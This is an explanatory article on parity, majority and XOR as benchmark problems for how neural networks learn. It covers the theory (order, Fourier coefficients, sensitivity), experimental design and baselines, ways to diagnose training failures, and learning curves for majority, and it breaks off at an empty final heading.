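# Parity, Majority and XOR as Test Problems for How Neural Networks Learn

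## The three functions and what makes each one easy or hard

Parity, majority and XOR are Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. Machine-learning researchers train neural networks on them as test problems. The correct answer is known for every possible input, whereas people can disagree about the right label for a photograph. Researchers can also set the difficulty exactly, by choosing how many bits the string has and how many of them matter, and compare the results with the predictions of learning theory. These old tests are still in use, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity on k bits as a long-standing hard case for networks trained by gradient methods.

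### Bit strings and the rules on them

A bit string of length n is a list of n values, each 0 or 1. There are 2^n such strings, which is 8 for n = 3 and 33,554,432 for n = 25. A Boolean function gives each string an output of 0 or 1, and its truth table lists every string with its output. Since each output can be chosen independently, there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, which is 256 for n = 3.

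XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Full parity extends the rule to any length: it returns 1 when an odd number of the n bits are 1. In sparse parity, or (n,k)-parity, only k of the n bits count, and the learner has to work out which. With n = 25 and k = 3 there are 2,300 possible triples. Majority returns 1 when more than half of the bits are 1, and experimenters usually take n odd so that ties cannot happen. For three bits the tables look like this:

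| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Much of the mathematics is simpler if one writes 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. Parity is then the product of the bits, because each −1 flips the sign, and majority is the sign of their sum.

### Networks, training and generalization error

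The simplest neural network is a single threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has one or more layers of further units, called hidden units, between the input and the output. Most current MLPs replace the sudden jump at the threshold with the ReLU function, max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 when it is not. An MLP with one hidden layer of r such units computes

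output = u1·h1 + u2·h2 + … + ur·hr, where hj = max(0, wj·x + bj).

Here x is the input string, wj·x is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit j, bj is a constant called the bias, and the u's are the output weights.

Training begins with random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of strings with their correct outputs, measures the network's error on the batch, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would change that error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next batch. The calculation, known as backpropagation, takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes the procedure and explains that a hard threshold doesn't work with it because the threshold's slope is zero everywhere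 except at the jump, where it is infinite.

The generalization error is the share of wrong answers on strings not used in training. Guessing gives an error of 50 percent on all the functions above (for majority, when n is odd), because half of the strings have output 1. When strings are long, the training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. With 25 bits, 10,000 examples cover about 0.03 percent of the strings. The examples alone do not determine the remaining outputs. If six of the eight rows of a three-bit truth table are known, four functions still fit. Whatever makes a learner choose one of them is its inductive bias, which is what a test on unseen strings examines.

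### Why XOR needs a hidden layer

Suppose that one threshold unit, with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t, computed XOR. Then:

- The string 00 gives 0, so t is at least 0.
- The strings 10 and 01 give 1, so w1 > t and w2 > t, and therefore w1 + w2 > 2t ≥ t.
- The string 11 gives 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ t, which contradicts the line above.

The four strings are the corners of a square, and the unit draws a straight line across it. No straight line puts 01 and 10 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other. A function is linearly separable if a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more inputs, can separate the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. Fahlman's *XOR* describes the problem as perhaps the simplest one in learning that is not linearly separable. Majority is linearly separable at every length, because a unit can compute it by giving each bit a weight of 1 and setting the threshold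 at n/2.

Adding one hidden unit lets a network compute XOR. In the network that Rumelhart and colleagues drew, the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with weight +1 and the hidden unit with weight −2. If only one input is 1, the output unit receives a sum of 1 and turns on. If both are 1, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

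### Computing parity by counting

The same approach works for longer parities, because parity depends only on how many ones the string contains, not on where they are. Rumelhart and colleagues described a layer of k hidden threshold units in which the first turns on when at least one bit is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output weights alternate between +1 and −1. If three bits are 1, three hidden units are on and the output receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four bits are 1, it receives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

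With ReLU units the count is k + 1. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, write out the weights for what they call a folklore result. Let q be the number of ones among the k relevant bits. Hidden unit j, for j from 0 to k, computes max(0, 2q + 1 − 2j), and the output weights are 1, −4, +8, −12 and so on, up to a size of 4k. For k = 3 the network goes through these values:

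| Ones (q) | h0 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h0 − 4h1 + 8h2 − 12h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is parity in +1/−1 form. *Complexity Matters* (2024) gets the same number of units by setting up linear equations. In its example with k = 5, the count of ones can take six values and there are six hidden units, so the output weights must satisfy six equations in six unknowns. When no relevant bit is 1, all six units are active. When exactly one is 1, the units output 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each further 1 switches off one more unit. This makes the system triangular, so it has a solution for any six target outputs. The same hidden layer can therefore produce majority, or any other rule that depends only on the count, with different output weights.

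A small MLP can therefore represent every function in this family, but finding the weights by training can be hard. Shoshani and Shamir prove that, for networks of this form, gradient descent with random noise added at each step makes no meaningful progress on parity from ordinary random starting weights, unless the number of steps is exponential in k. Their proof covers one measure of error, the correlation between output and target. A number of examples proportional to n does contain enough information to identify the relevant bits, because parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and can be solved by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for such equations.

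### How the functions became standard tests

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made parity prominent in *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book about what machines with a single trainable layer can compute. These machines had a layer of fixed yes-or-no tests between the input and the final threshold, and each test could depend on only some of the input bits. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a function as the smallest number r for which a weighted vote over tests of at most r bits each can compute it. Majority has order 1. XOR has order 2, since adding the test "both bits are 1" is enough, and the hidden unit described earlier computes that test. Parity of n bits has order n, so at least one test has to depend on every input bit.

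Suppose a weighted vote of tests on at most r bits each could compute the parity of n bits. Each test is a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits, so the weighted vote is too, and its sign gives the parity. Shuffling the bits doesn't change their parity, so averaging the polynomial over all shuffles preserves its sign. The average depends only on the number of ones, and it is a polynomial of degree at most r in that number. As the number of ones goes from 0 to n, the sign switches n times. A polynomial that crosses zero n times has degree at least n, so r must be at least n.

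Theorists now call the order the threshold degree: the least degree of a real polynomial whose sign gives the function. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) lists other names, including "sign degree" and "voting polynomial degree", and credits the averaging argument to Minsky and Papert. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) proves a 1991 conjecture that, when n is large, nearly every Boolean function has a threshold degree of n/2, or one of the two whole numbers nearest to n/2 if n is odd. Majority and parity are therefore both unusual, since they are at opposite ends of the scale.

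Minsky and Papert knew that enough hidden units can support any mapping from input to output, but they saw no reliable rule for training those units. Rumelhart and colleagues proposed backpropagation as such a rule, so XOR and parity were obvious tests. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and reported only two runs that got stuck. They also solved parity problems with two to eight inputs. In a four-input run, which took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 strings, the hidden units ended up counting the zeros in the input, a mirror image of the construction above. *N-bit parity* is a recent re-run of that demonstration. In its main four-input run, two of the four hidden units followed the count, while the other two responded most strongly to strings with a middling number of ones. The re-run used a different input coding and different starting biases, so it does not cast doubt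 on the 1985 result, but it shows that gradient descent can also reach solutions that only partly count.

By the end of the 1980s, so many papers had reported XOR and parity results under different conditions that the results were hard to compare. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University compiled a set of benchmark problems to encourage "precise and uniform reporting of results". Its XOR entry calls the problem the most popular learning benchmark in the recent literature. The entry specifies two standard networks, one with two hidden units and nine trainable weights, and the other with one hidden unit, direct connections from input to output, and seven weights. *Parity*, Fahlman's entry on that problem, states that a network without direct connections needs at least as many hidden units as inputs, and it lists training times from 1988 that roughly quadrupled with each added bit.

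These early experiments tested whether gradient descent could fit parity at all, which was the open question in 1985. The experimenters trained the network on all 2^n strings, usually until it got every one right, so there were no unseen strings on which to measure generalization error. Measuring it requires an n large enough that the training examples cover only some of the strings.

### Fourier coefficients, sensitivity and description length

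Order describes only what an exact solution must contain. To measure how far a partial solution can get, theorists use Fourier coefficients. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) defines the coefficient for a subset S of the bits as the average, over all input strings, of the function's output times the parity of S, with both written as +1 or −1. This average is a correlation. It is 1 when the function is the parity of S, and 0 when the two agree on exactly half the strings. Every Boolean function is a sum of parities, each multiplied by its coefficient, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

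For three bits, majority works out as

majority(x1, x2, x3) = ½(x1 + x2 + x3) − ½·x1·x2·x3.

The string +1, +1, +1 gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and +1, +1, −1 gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, both of which match the majority. Each single bit has a coefficient of ½, so someone who knows only x1 and guesses that the majority agrees with it is right 75 percent of the time. With 25 bits, the coefficient of each bit is about 0.16 and the same guess is right 58 percent of the time. Each bit is then only a weak hint, but the hints from all 25 bits add up.

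Parity on three bits is the single term x1·x2·x3, with a coefficient of 1, and all its other coefficients are 0. Knowing only two of the bits doesn't help predict the output. If a rule ignores at least one bit, flipping that bit leaves the rule's output the same but reverses the parity. The rule is therefore right on exactly one string in each such pair, or half of all strings. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) calls parity "maximally nonlinear" in this sense, since no weighted sum of functions that each combine fewer than n bits approximates it better than chance.

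That statement holds for the weighted sum but not for its sign. The term −½·x1·x2·x3 in the formula for majority makes majority and parity disagree on six of the eight strings, so a single threshold unit that computes the opposite of majority matches three-bit parity 75 percent of the time. At n = 25, plain majority agrees with parity on 58 percent of all strings. These correlations arise because the units give every bit an equal weight. Shoshani and Shamir show that for threshold units with random weights, which are what training starts from, the typical correlation with a parity of k bits shrinks exponentially as k grows.

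Sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. For three-bit majority, flipping one bit of 000 or 111 changes nothing. In each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two matching bits changes the output, but flipping the third does not. The average is therefore 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. For three-bit parity, every flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 3, the highest possible value. Rumelhart and colleagues called parity very difficult because the most similar strings require different answers.

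The gap in sensitivity between parity and majority widens with length. A bit of a 25-bit string decides the majority only when the other 24 split evenly, which happens with probability 0.161, so majority has a sensitivity of 25 × 0.161, or about 4.03, compared with 25 for parity. O'Donnell shows that majority's sensitivity grows as the square root of 2n/π, while parity's is n. For odd n, majority still has the highest sensitivity of any function in which changing a 0 to a 1 can never turn the output from 1 to 0. The scale can differ between papers, and *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) also uses a version divided by n, on which full parity scores 1. Undivided, the sensitivity of sparse parity is k, the maximum for any function of k bits.

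Judged by description length instead, parity and majority are both simple. The general form of this measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the truth table. Programs for parity ("add the bits and return the remainder after division by 2") and majority are both one line long at any n. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so experimenters use substitutes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) writes the output column as one long string and applies Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ordinary file compression. A column such as 10101010… has as many ones as zeros and still compresses to almost nothing. Researchers have used this substitute often, including in the work behind the claim of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*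 (2023) that networks lean toward simple functions.

How simple parity is depends heavily on the language used to describe it. The same 2018 paper also measures functions by the number of operations in a small "sum of products" expression, which is an OR of several ANDs. Written that way, parity needs 2^(n−1) terms with all n bits in each, which means four terms for n = 3 and 16,777,216 for n = 25. If XOR is a basic operation, 24 operations are enough for n = 25.

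At n = 25 the measures compare as follows. The last column is for a truth table filled in by coin flips.

| Measure | Majority | Parity of 3 hidden bits | Parity of all 25 bits | Random function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | one line | one line | one line | about as long as the table |
| Order | 1 | 3 | 25 | typically 12 or 13 |
| Largest Fourier coefficient | 0.16, on each single bit and on all 25 together | 1, on the three bits | 1, on all 25 bits | about 0.001 |
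| Sensitivity | 4.03 | 3 | 25 | about 12.5 |

Full parity and majority can both be computed by short programs, while a random function needs a long one. Yet full parity has a higher order and a higher sensitivity than a random function. The rankings by order and by sensitivity also differ, since parity of three hidden bits has a higher order than majority but a lower sensitivity.

These disagreements make parity an informative test. A learner that preferred short programs could learn a parity on 25 bits with zero error from about 35 random examples, because that many examples almost always rule out every other parity on those bits. A learner that preferred low sensitivity would fit the same examples with a smoother function and do no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Majority cannot separate the two preferences in this way. It is a short program with fairly low sensitivity, so either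 learner would favor it over most functions that fit the examples.

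## Setting up the experiment: data, baselines and reasons for failure

Two parity experiments can look alike but answer different questions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tests whether ordinary gradient training can find a sparse parity at all. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) measures how accuracy on parity changes with the amount of training data, both for MLPs and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The table below lists the main settings of each experiment, which anyone designing a new test also has to choose.

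| Choice | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits n and relevant bits k | n = 10, 20 or 30; k = 2, 3 or 4 | k is half of n |
| Which bits are relevant | a random subset | a random subset |
| Training data | new strings at every step, 1 to 1,024 at a time | a fixed set of 2,400 to 240,000 strings, or new strings at every step |
| Input coding | +1/−1 | +1/−1 |
| Noise | none in the main runs | none, or up to 40 percent of labels flipped |
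| Runs per setting | 25 | at least 5 |
| Learning rates | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | 0.0003 for the MLP, 0.0001 for the transformer |
| End of training | at most 100,000 steps | a step limit, or 99.99 percent training accuracy |
| Reported result | whether at least 5 of the 25 runs solved the problem at some learning rate | average accuracy |

### Choosing the function

Together, n and k determine how many candidates the learner has to choose from. There are 1,140 ways to pick 3 bits out of 20, and 15,504 ways to pick 5. If k stays fixed while n grows, the test measures how well a network finds a few relevant bits among more and more irrelevant ones. In the 2026 experiment, k grows with n. Going from 16 to 22 bits raises k from 8 to 11 and the number of candidates from 12,870 to 705,432, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change.

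When n is large, the experimenter can test on only a sample of the strings. Barak and colleagues used 8,192. At that size, the measured accuracy of a network that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, so a score of 51 percent is weak evidence of learning. When n is small, training on freshly drawn strings amounts to training on the whole truth table. At n = 10 there are only 1,024 strings, and 5,000 random draws will include all but about eight of them.

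An ordinary MLP draws its starting weights from the same distribution for every input, so it makes no difference whether the relevant bits are the first three or a random three. But a convolutional network combines neighbouring inputs, and might learn from three adjacent bits more easily than from three scattered ones. Drawing a new subset for every run guards against this. Full parity has only one possible subset to find, so a program with the parity rule built in would need no examples.

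### Choosing the data

A network trained on new strings at every step has no fixed set to memorize, and at large n its training and test accuracy measure the same thing. But the number of examples equals the number of steps times the batch size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more steps. A fixed training set lets the two vary separately. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) trained MLPs with 10 to 100,000 hidden units on fixed sets of 100 to 1,000,000 strings. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, so a sample complexity measured at one width doesn't carry over to another.

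The experimenter also has to choose the number of training steps. In the 2026 experiment, 10,000 steps with 256 strings each come to 320 passes over a set of 8,000 strings, but only 32 passes over a set of 80,000. Comparing the two sets at equal steps shows which one gives better results for a fixed amount of training. To measure the effect of the extra examples alone, the experimenter has to increase the number of steps with the size of the set, as some of the paper's other runs do.

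Some experimenters still train on every row of the truth table, as researchers did in the 1980s. Erdal and Schwenker (2022) did so in *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* because they wanted to study optimization rather than generalization.

An MLP can compute the same functions with 0/1 inputs as with +1/−1 inputs, because rescaling the first-layer weights and shifting the biases converts a network for one coding into a network for the other. Training can still differ, because the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. An input of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, while an input of −1 changes it. The coding also affects how fast networks learn majority.

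Noise can be added to the labels or to the inputs. Label noise flips each label with some probability p. If the test labels contain the same noise, a network that has learned the rule perfectly still scores only 1 − p on average, or 80 percent with 20 percent noise. *TESLA* (2026), a paper on activation functions, explains this for its own parity tests. Testing on clean labels keeps label noise from lowering the score, and *Sometimes less is more* reports scores on both noisy and clean labels.

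*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses input noise, which flips each bit of the string independently with probability p after the experimenter has computed the label. For parity on uniformly random strings, this is equivalent to label noise at a higher rate. The label is wrong for the altered string when an odd number of the k relevant bits have flipped, which happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2p)^k)/2. At p = 0.1, that is about 30 percent for k = 4 and 49 percent for k = 20, and at 49 percent there is almost nothing left to learn from. For majority at the same p, the error rate levels off at about 20 percent as the string gets longer, because a few flips change the result only when the vote was close.

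### Choosing the runs

Runs on sparse parity often end with accuracy near either 50 or 100 percent, depending a lot on the random starting weights. An average of 75 percent may mean that half the runs solved the problem and the rest learned nothing. *Trapped by simplicity* therefore reports the share of networks that learned its parity on 4 of 20 bits. Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, report the average accuracy, the minimum and the share of formulas learned perfectly. The choice of measure mattered in their comparison on large formulas, where a decision tree had high accuracy throughout but learned no formula perfectly, while the MLP learned them all.

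Failures are weak evidence when there are only a few runs. If five out of five runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If 25 out of 25 fail, the bound is 11 percent. Barak and colleagues counted a setting as solved if a fifth of the runs succeeded at the best of four learning rates. That is a sensible way to test whether training can find parity, but a poor guide to how a typical run will go.

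A bad learning rate can make an easy problem look impossible. Sutro Group's *Sparse Parity* (2026), an informal report on experiments run largely by AI agents, started from an MLP that was stuck at 54 percent on 3 relevant bits out of 20. The network reached 99 percent after the group cut the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1, raised the batch size from 1 to 32 and increased the training set from 200 strings to 500. The group made all three changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one was decisive. The group also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, from 0.001 to 2. Only values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. A report that a network can't learn parity is therefore only as reliable as the search over settings behind it. That search should use validation strings separate from the final test strings, and the validation labels count toward the examples used.

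The stopping rule also affects the result. Ending a run when the network fits its training set saves time, but it rules out observing grokking, in which the network starts to answer correctly on new strings long after it fits the training set. Edelman and colleagues found that networks needed many more steps to succeed with training sets that were just large enough than with larger ones, so a short step limit makes the smaller sets look inadequate.

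### A lookup table and a nearest-neighbour rule on ten bits

Only accuracy on unseen strings measures generalization. Suppose the task is full parity on 10 bits, and the training set is 512 of the 1,024 strings, chosen at random without repeats. (Drawing 512 times with repeats would give only about 403 different strings.) A lookup table that stores the 512 answers and guesses on the rest gets about 256 of the rest right, so it scores about 75 percent on the whole truth table but only about 50 percent on the unseen strings. If it stored 900 strings, it would score about 94 percent on the whole table and still about 50 percent on the unseen strings.

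A nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of the stored string that differs from the new one in the fewest bits. On full parity, every string has ten neighbours one flip away, and all ten have the opposite parity. The rule can therefore be right on an unseen string only if none of its ten neighbours is in the training set. This happens for about one unseen string in 1,080, so accuracy on unseen strings is about 0.1 percent. The rule scores 50 percent on the whole truth table, the same as a coin flip, which hides its failure on unseen strings.

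Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, proves more broadly that when only one string is missing from the training data, nearest-neighbour votes, decision trees and kernel methods that give closer strings more weight all get that string wrong. These methods fail less consistently when training strings are sparse. With 25 bits and 10,000 examples, the nearest training string is usually three or four flips away, and its parity matches the test string's about 53 percent of the time.

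Similarity is more useful when only some of the bits count. For parity on 3 of 10 bits, flipping any of the seven irrelevant bits doesn't change the answer, so copying the answer of a randomly chosen stored neighbour one flip away is right 70 percent of the time. In general, when nearly every string has such a neighbour, the error rate of this rule is the function's sensitivity divided by n. A network that scores 70 percent on the ten-bit task is well above chance but may have learned nothing beyond similarity.

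### The counting limit

Each label carries one bit of information, so m examples can distinguish at most 2^m candidate subsets. With n = 20 and k = 3, there are 1,140 candidates. Ten examples can distinguish at most 1,024, so any learner needs at least 11 to be sure of the answer. In general, the lower bound on the number of examples is the base-2 logarithm of the number of k-bit subsets, which grows roughly as k log n.

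In practice, slightly more examples are enough. A wrong triple matches each random label half the time, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong triples that still fit is 1,139/2^20, or about 0.001. Consistent with this, the Sutro Group's search through all 1,140 triples needed 20 examples and took 0.009 seconds. Its MLP needed 500 examples and took 0.12 seconds.

The counting limit covers only the information in the data, not the computing time needed to find the answer. Trying every subset takes time that grows as n^k, and statistical query theory predicts that gradient training needs a similar amount of computation. Experimenters can use the counting limit as a baseline to check whether the data contain enough information to determine the answer.

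### Gaussian elimination by hand

For noiseless parity, Gaussian elimination avoids the search. Let s1 be 1 if the first bit is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the other bits. Each example then gives one equation in the s's modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians call this number system the two-element field, or GF(2). Here are five examples with n = 4:

| Example | String | Label | Equation |
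|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 | s1 + s2 = 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 | s2 + s3 = 1 |
| C | 1010 | 0 | s1 + s3 = 0 |
| D | 0111 | 1 | s2 + s3 + s4 = 1 |
| E | 1111 | 0 | s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 = 0 |

Adding two equations cancels every term that they share:

- B + D gives s4 = 0.
- A + E gives s3 + s4 = 1, so s3 = 1.
- B then gives s2 = 0, and A gives s1 = 1.

The label is the parity of bits 1 and 3. Example C adds no information because it is the sum of A and B. Without E, both this parity and bit 2 alone would have fitted the data.

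For this reason, four random examples are often too few. Cut the Knot's *Probability of Degenerate Random Matrix in Z(2)* derives the chance that n random strings of n bits determine the answer as the product of (1 − 1/2^j) for j from 1 to n. For n = 4 this is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16, or 31 percent, and for long strings it is about 29 percent. At n = 20, one extra example raises the chance to 58 percent, and ten raise it to 99.9 percent. The Sutro Group solved a 20-bit problem from 21 examples in half a millisecond, but on many other random draws 21 examples would have left several answers open.

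Software for ordinary linear algebra can make strings look independent when they are dependent modulo 2. Cook (2026) points out in *random binary matrices* that a matrix of zeros and ones is more likely to be invertible over the real numbers than modulo 2. For example, strings A, B and C are linearly independent in ordinary arithmetic, but A and B add up to C modulo 2.

Plain elimination fails when labels are wrong. If the label of C were 1, then A + B and C would contradict each other and the equations would have no solution. If instead the label of E were wrong, elimination would return bit 2 as the answer, with no sign of an error. In the Sutro Group's tests, the basic method failed at 1 percent label noise. A variant that looks for error-free subsets of the examples worked with 10 to 15 percent.

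### Comparison with a logic minimizer

Subset search and elimination both assume that the answer is a parity. A network doesn't have this assumption built in, so it is hardly fair to expect it to learn from 20 or 30 examples. Logic minimizers, which engineers use in circuit design to find a short formula for a truth table, are a fairer comparison. Espresso, a widely used one, builds an OR of ANDs that reproduces all the known rows. It treats the unknown rows as "don't-cares" and assigns them whichever outputs make the formula shorter. In effect, it is a learner with an explicit inductive bias toward formulas with few terms.

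*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) compares Espresso with trained networks on random rules that depend on 8 of the input bits, using 20 seeds per setting. With 15 bits and 1,000 examples, Espresso averaged 83.9 percent accuracy and a ReLU network 72.7 percent. With 4,000 examples, Espresso got every string right. However, its running time on 4,000 examples rose from about 1.3 seconds at 15 bits to 578 seconds at 23 bits.

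Their scores for 12 and 15 bits cover the whole truth table, including the training rows, so the lookup-table problem applies. At 12 bits with 500 examples, a lookup table would score 56 percent. Espresso's 77.8 percent corresponds to 74.7 percent on the unseen rows. At 15 bits the correction is small, because 1,000 examples are 3 percent of the table.

These random rules aren't parities, and Espresso is poorly suited to full parity. It shortens a formula by merging a row whose output is 1 with neighbouring rows that aren't known to be 0. In full parity, every neighbour of a 1 is a 0, so merging a known row with a single unseen neighbour always adds a wrong answer. When the parity depends on only 3 bits, merging across the irrelevant bits is correct, and the exact formula has four terms.

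A formula that reproduces the known rows may still generalize poorly. *OPTDTALS* (2024) used the benchmarks of a 2020 logic-synthesis contest, which have separate training and test rows for each of 100 functions. An exact synthesis program built circuits from the training rows, but they were huge and overfitted. Decision trees are another common baseline, but they usually choose one bit at a time, and a single bit carries no information about a parity. The best tree in the Sutro Group's tests reached 92.5 percent accuracy on the parity of 3 bits out of 20.

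### Finding out why a network failed

Training accuracy helps to separate the possible causes of a low test score. *Sometimes less is more* reports transformer runs on 18-bit strings with 9 relevant bits. With 2,400 training strings and a limit of 10,000 steps, average accuracy was 99.3 percent on the training strings and 53.7 percent on new ones, so the network had memorized its examples. With 80,000 strings and the same limit, accuracy was 50.6 percent on the training strings and 50.1 percent on new ones, so the network hadn't fitted even the training data. Ten times as many steps brought both figures to 100 percent, which shows that the network was large enough and the 80,000 examples were sufficient, but training had ended too soon.

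Whether there are too few examples depends on the network and training method. There are 48,620 ways to choose 9 bits out of 18, so by the counting limit 16 examples might identify the right choice, and 2,400 are far more than enough for elimination. The Sutro Group made a related mistake with 5 relevant bits out of 20. It concluded that the problem was impractical after its network stuck at 61.5 percent accuracy with 200 training strings, but the network reached 100 percent with 5,000.

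It is harder to tell a network that cannot represent the function from one that has failed to find the right weights. Erdal and Schwenker trained two kinds of network on complete parity tables of n bits, for n from 5 to 9, with 100 runs each. One kind had n hidden units, just enough for the counting construction, and the other had 2^(n−1), enough to give each string with output 1 its own unit. The large networks averaged 95 to 97 percent accuracy at every length, while the accuracy of the small ones fell as n grew, dropping by about 10 percent by 9 bits. Exact weights for the small networks exist, but training failed to find them. Widening a network can fix either problem, so an improvement doesn't show which one the network had. Writing out a set of working weights proves that a network can represent the function. Fitting a small training set doesn't, because a network that is too limited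 for the full function may still fit a few dozen strings.

Averaging over runs can blur all of these patterns, so the table below applies to single runs. Here p is the fraction of labels flipped, which is the same in training and test data.

| Cause | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen strings | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the function | Below 100 percent on a large set, however long training lasts | About the same as on the training strings | Write out weights that compute the function, or prove that none exist |
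| Training has not found the solution | Often near 50 percent on a large set | Near 50 percent | Keep the data and the network; train longer, and try other learning rates and starting weights |
| There are too few examples | Near 100 percent | Near 50 percent; sometimes far lower on full parity with small n | Train well past the point of fit, then add examples with the other settings unchanged |
| Noisy labels lower the score of a network that has learned the rule | About 1 − p | About 1 − p on noisy labels, near 100 percent on clean ones | Score the network on clean labels |
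| The network has memorized noisy labels | Above 1 − p | Below 1 − p on noisy labels, below 100 percent on clean ones | Train again on the same strings with clean labels |

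## Majority: measuring how error falls with more examples

A learning curve plots a network's average generalization error against the number of training examples, m. Majority suits this measurement because a network with no hidden units can compute it, so a high error cannot be due to the network being too small.

### The worst-case bound

Learning theory predicts the curve from the variety of functions that a network can compute. The usual measure of this variety is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension D, the size of the largest set of input strings that the network can label in every possible way. A threshold unit with two inputs has D = 3 because it can produce all eight labellings of 00, 01 and 10, but cannot produce XOR once 11 is added. With n inputs and an adjustable threshold, D is n + 1.

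For the hardest distribution of inputs, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is D/m, up to a constant factor. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues call this the fundamental result of the classical theory in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). For majority on 25 bits, it means an error of roughly 10 percent at 260 examples and 5 percent at 520.

The bound is pessimistic for any single task because the hardest task can be a different one at each m. Suppose the possible tasks have learning curves of the form c·e^(−cm), each with its own c. Each curve falls exponentially, but at a given m the highest curve is the one with c = 1/m, and its error is about 0.37/m. The bound follows the highest curve at each m, so the curve for one fixed task can drop far below it.

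### An exponential curve for 25 bits

In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks* (1988), Ahmad and Tesauro measured how error on majority falls with more training examples. Their networks connected the inputs directly to one output unit with a smoothed threshold. They trained each network by backpropagation on random strings, tested it on other random strings, and averaged most results over several runs.

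With 25 inputs, the logarithm of the error fell linearly with the number of examples, m, at a slope of about −0.01. The error was therefore proportional to e^(−0.01m), and every 100 extra examples divided it by about 2.7. If the line starts at 50 percent, the error is 6.8 percent at 200 examples and 0.9 percent at 400. Under a 1/m law, going from 200 to 400 examples would only have halved the error to 3.4 percent.

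To test how the curve depends on n, Ahmad and Tesauro trained networks with roughly 20 to 60 inputs on 3n, 5n and 7n examples. At each multiple, the error stayed about the same as n grew, so the number of examples needed for a fixed error grows linearly with n. They had first tried to read the growth rate off a log-log plot, but their values of n covered too narrow a range to give a reliable slope. The worst-case bound also implies linear growth with n, but it differs from the measured curve in how error falls with m.

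### Input coding

Ahmad and Tesauro repeated the measurements with inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Training was faster, and generalization at a given m improved by about 5 to 10 percent. The error still fell exponentially with m, and the number of examples needed still grew linearly with n, so the coding changed only the constants.

They suggest this happens because 0/1 coding treats the two outputs unequally. An input of 0 leaves its weight unchanged, and at n = 25 a string with majority 1 contains 14.5 ones on average, compared with 10.5 for a string with majority 0. A mistake on a string with majority 1 therefore changes more weights on average and moves the boundary further. With +1/−1 coding, every mistake changes all 25 weights.

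### Border strings

A border string is one in which flipping one bit can change the majority. At n = 25, these are the strings with 12 or 13 ones, and they make up 31 percent of all strings. In each, 13 of the 25 possible flips change the majority.

When Ahmad and Tesauro trained only on border strings, the error fell faster than exponentially. These strings lie closest to the boundary, so they rule out more wrong positions for it. If the training set contained none, the network could just as well learn a threshold one higher or one lower than majority's. The other strings also helped, since a random training set containing b border strings gave a lower error than b border strings alone.

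An experimenter has to know the function to pick out its border strings. Results from such training sets show how well a teacher could do and are not comparable with sample complexities measured on random strings.

### How many examples for a perfect network?

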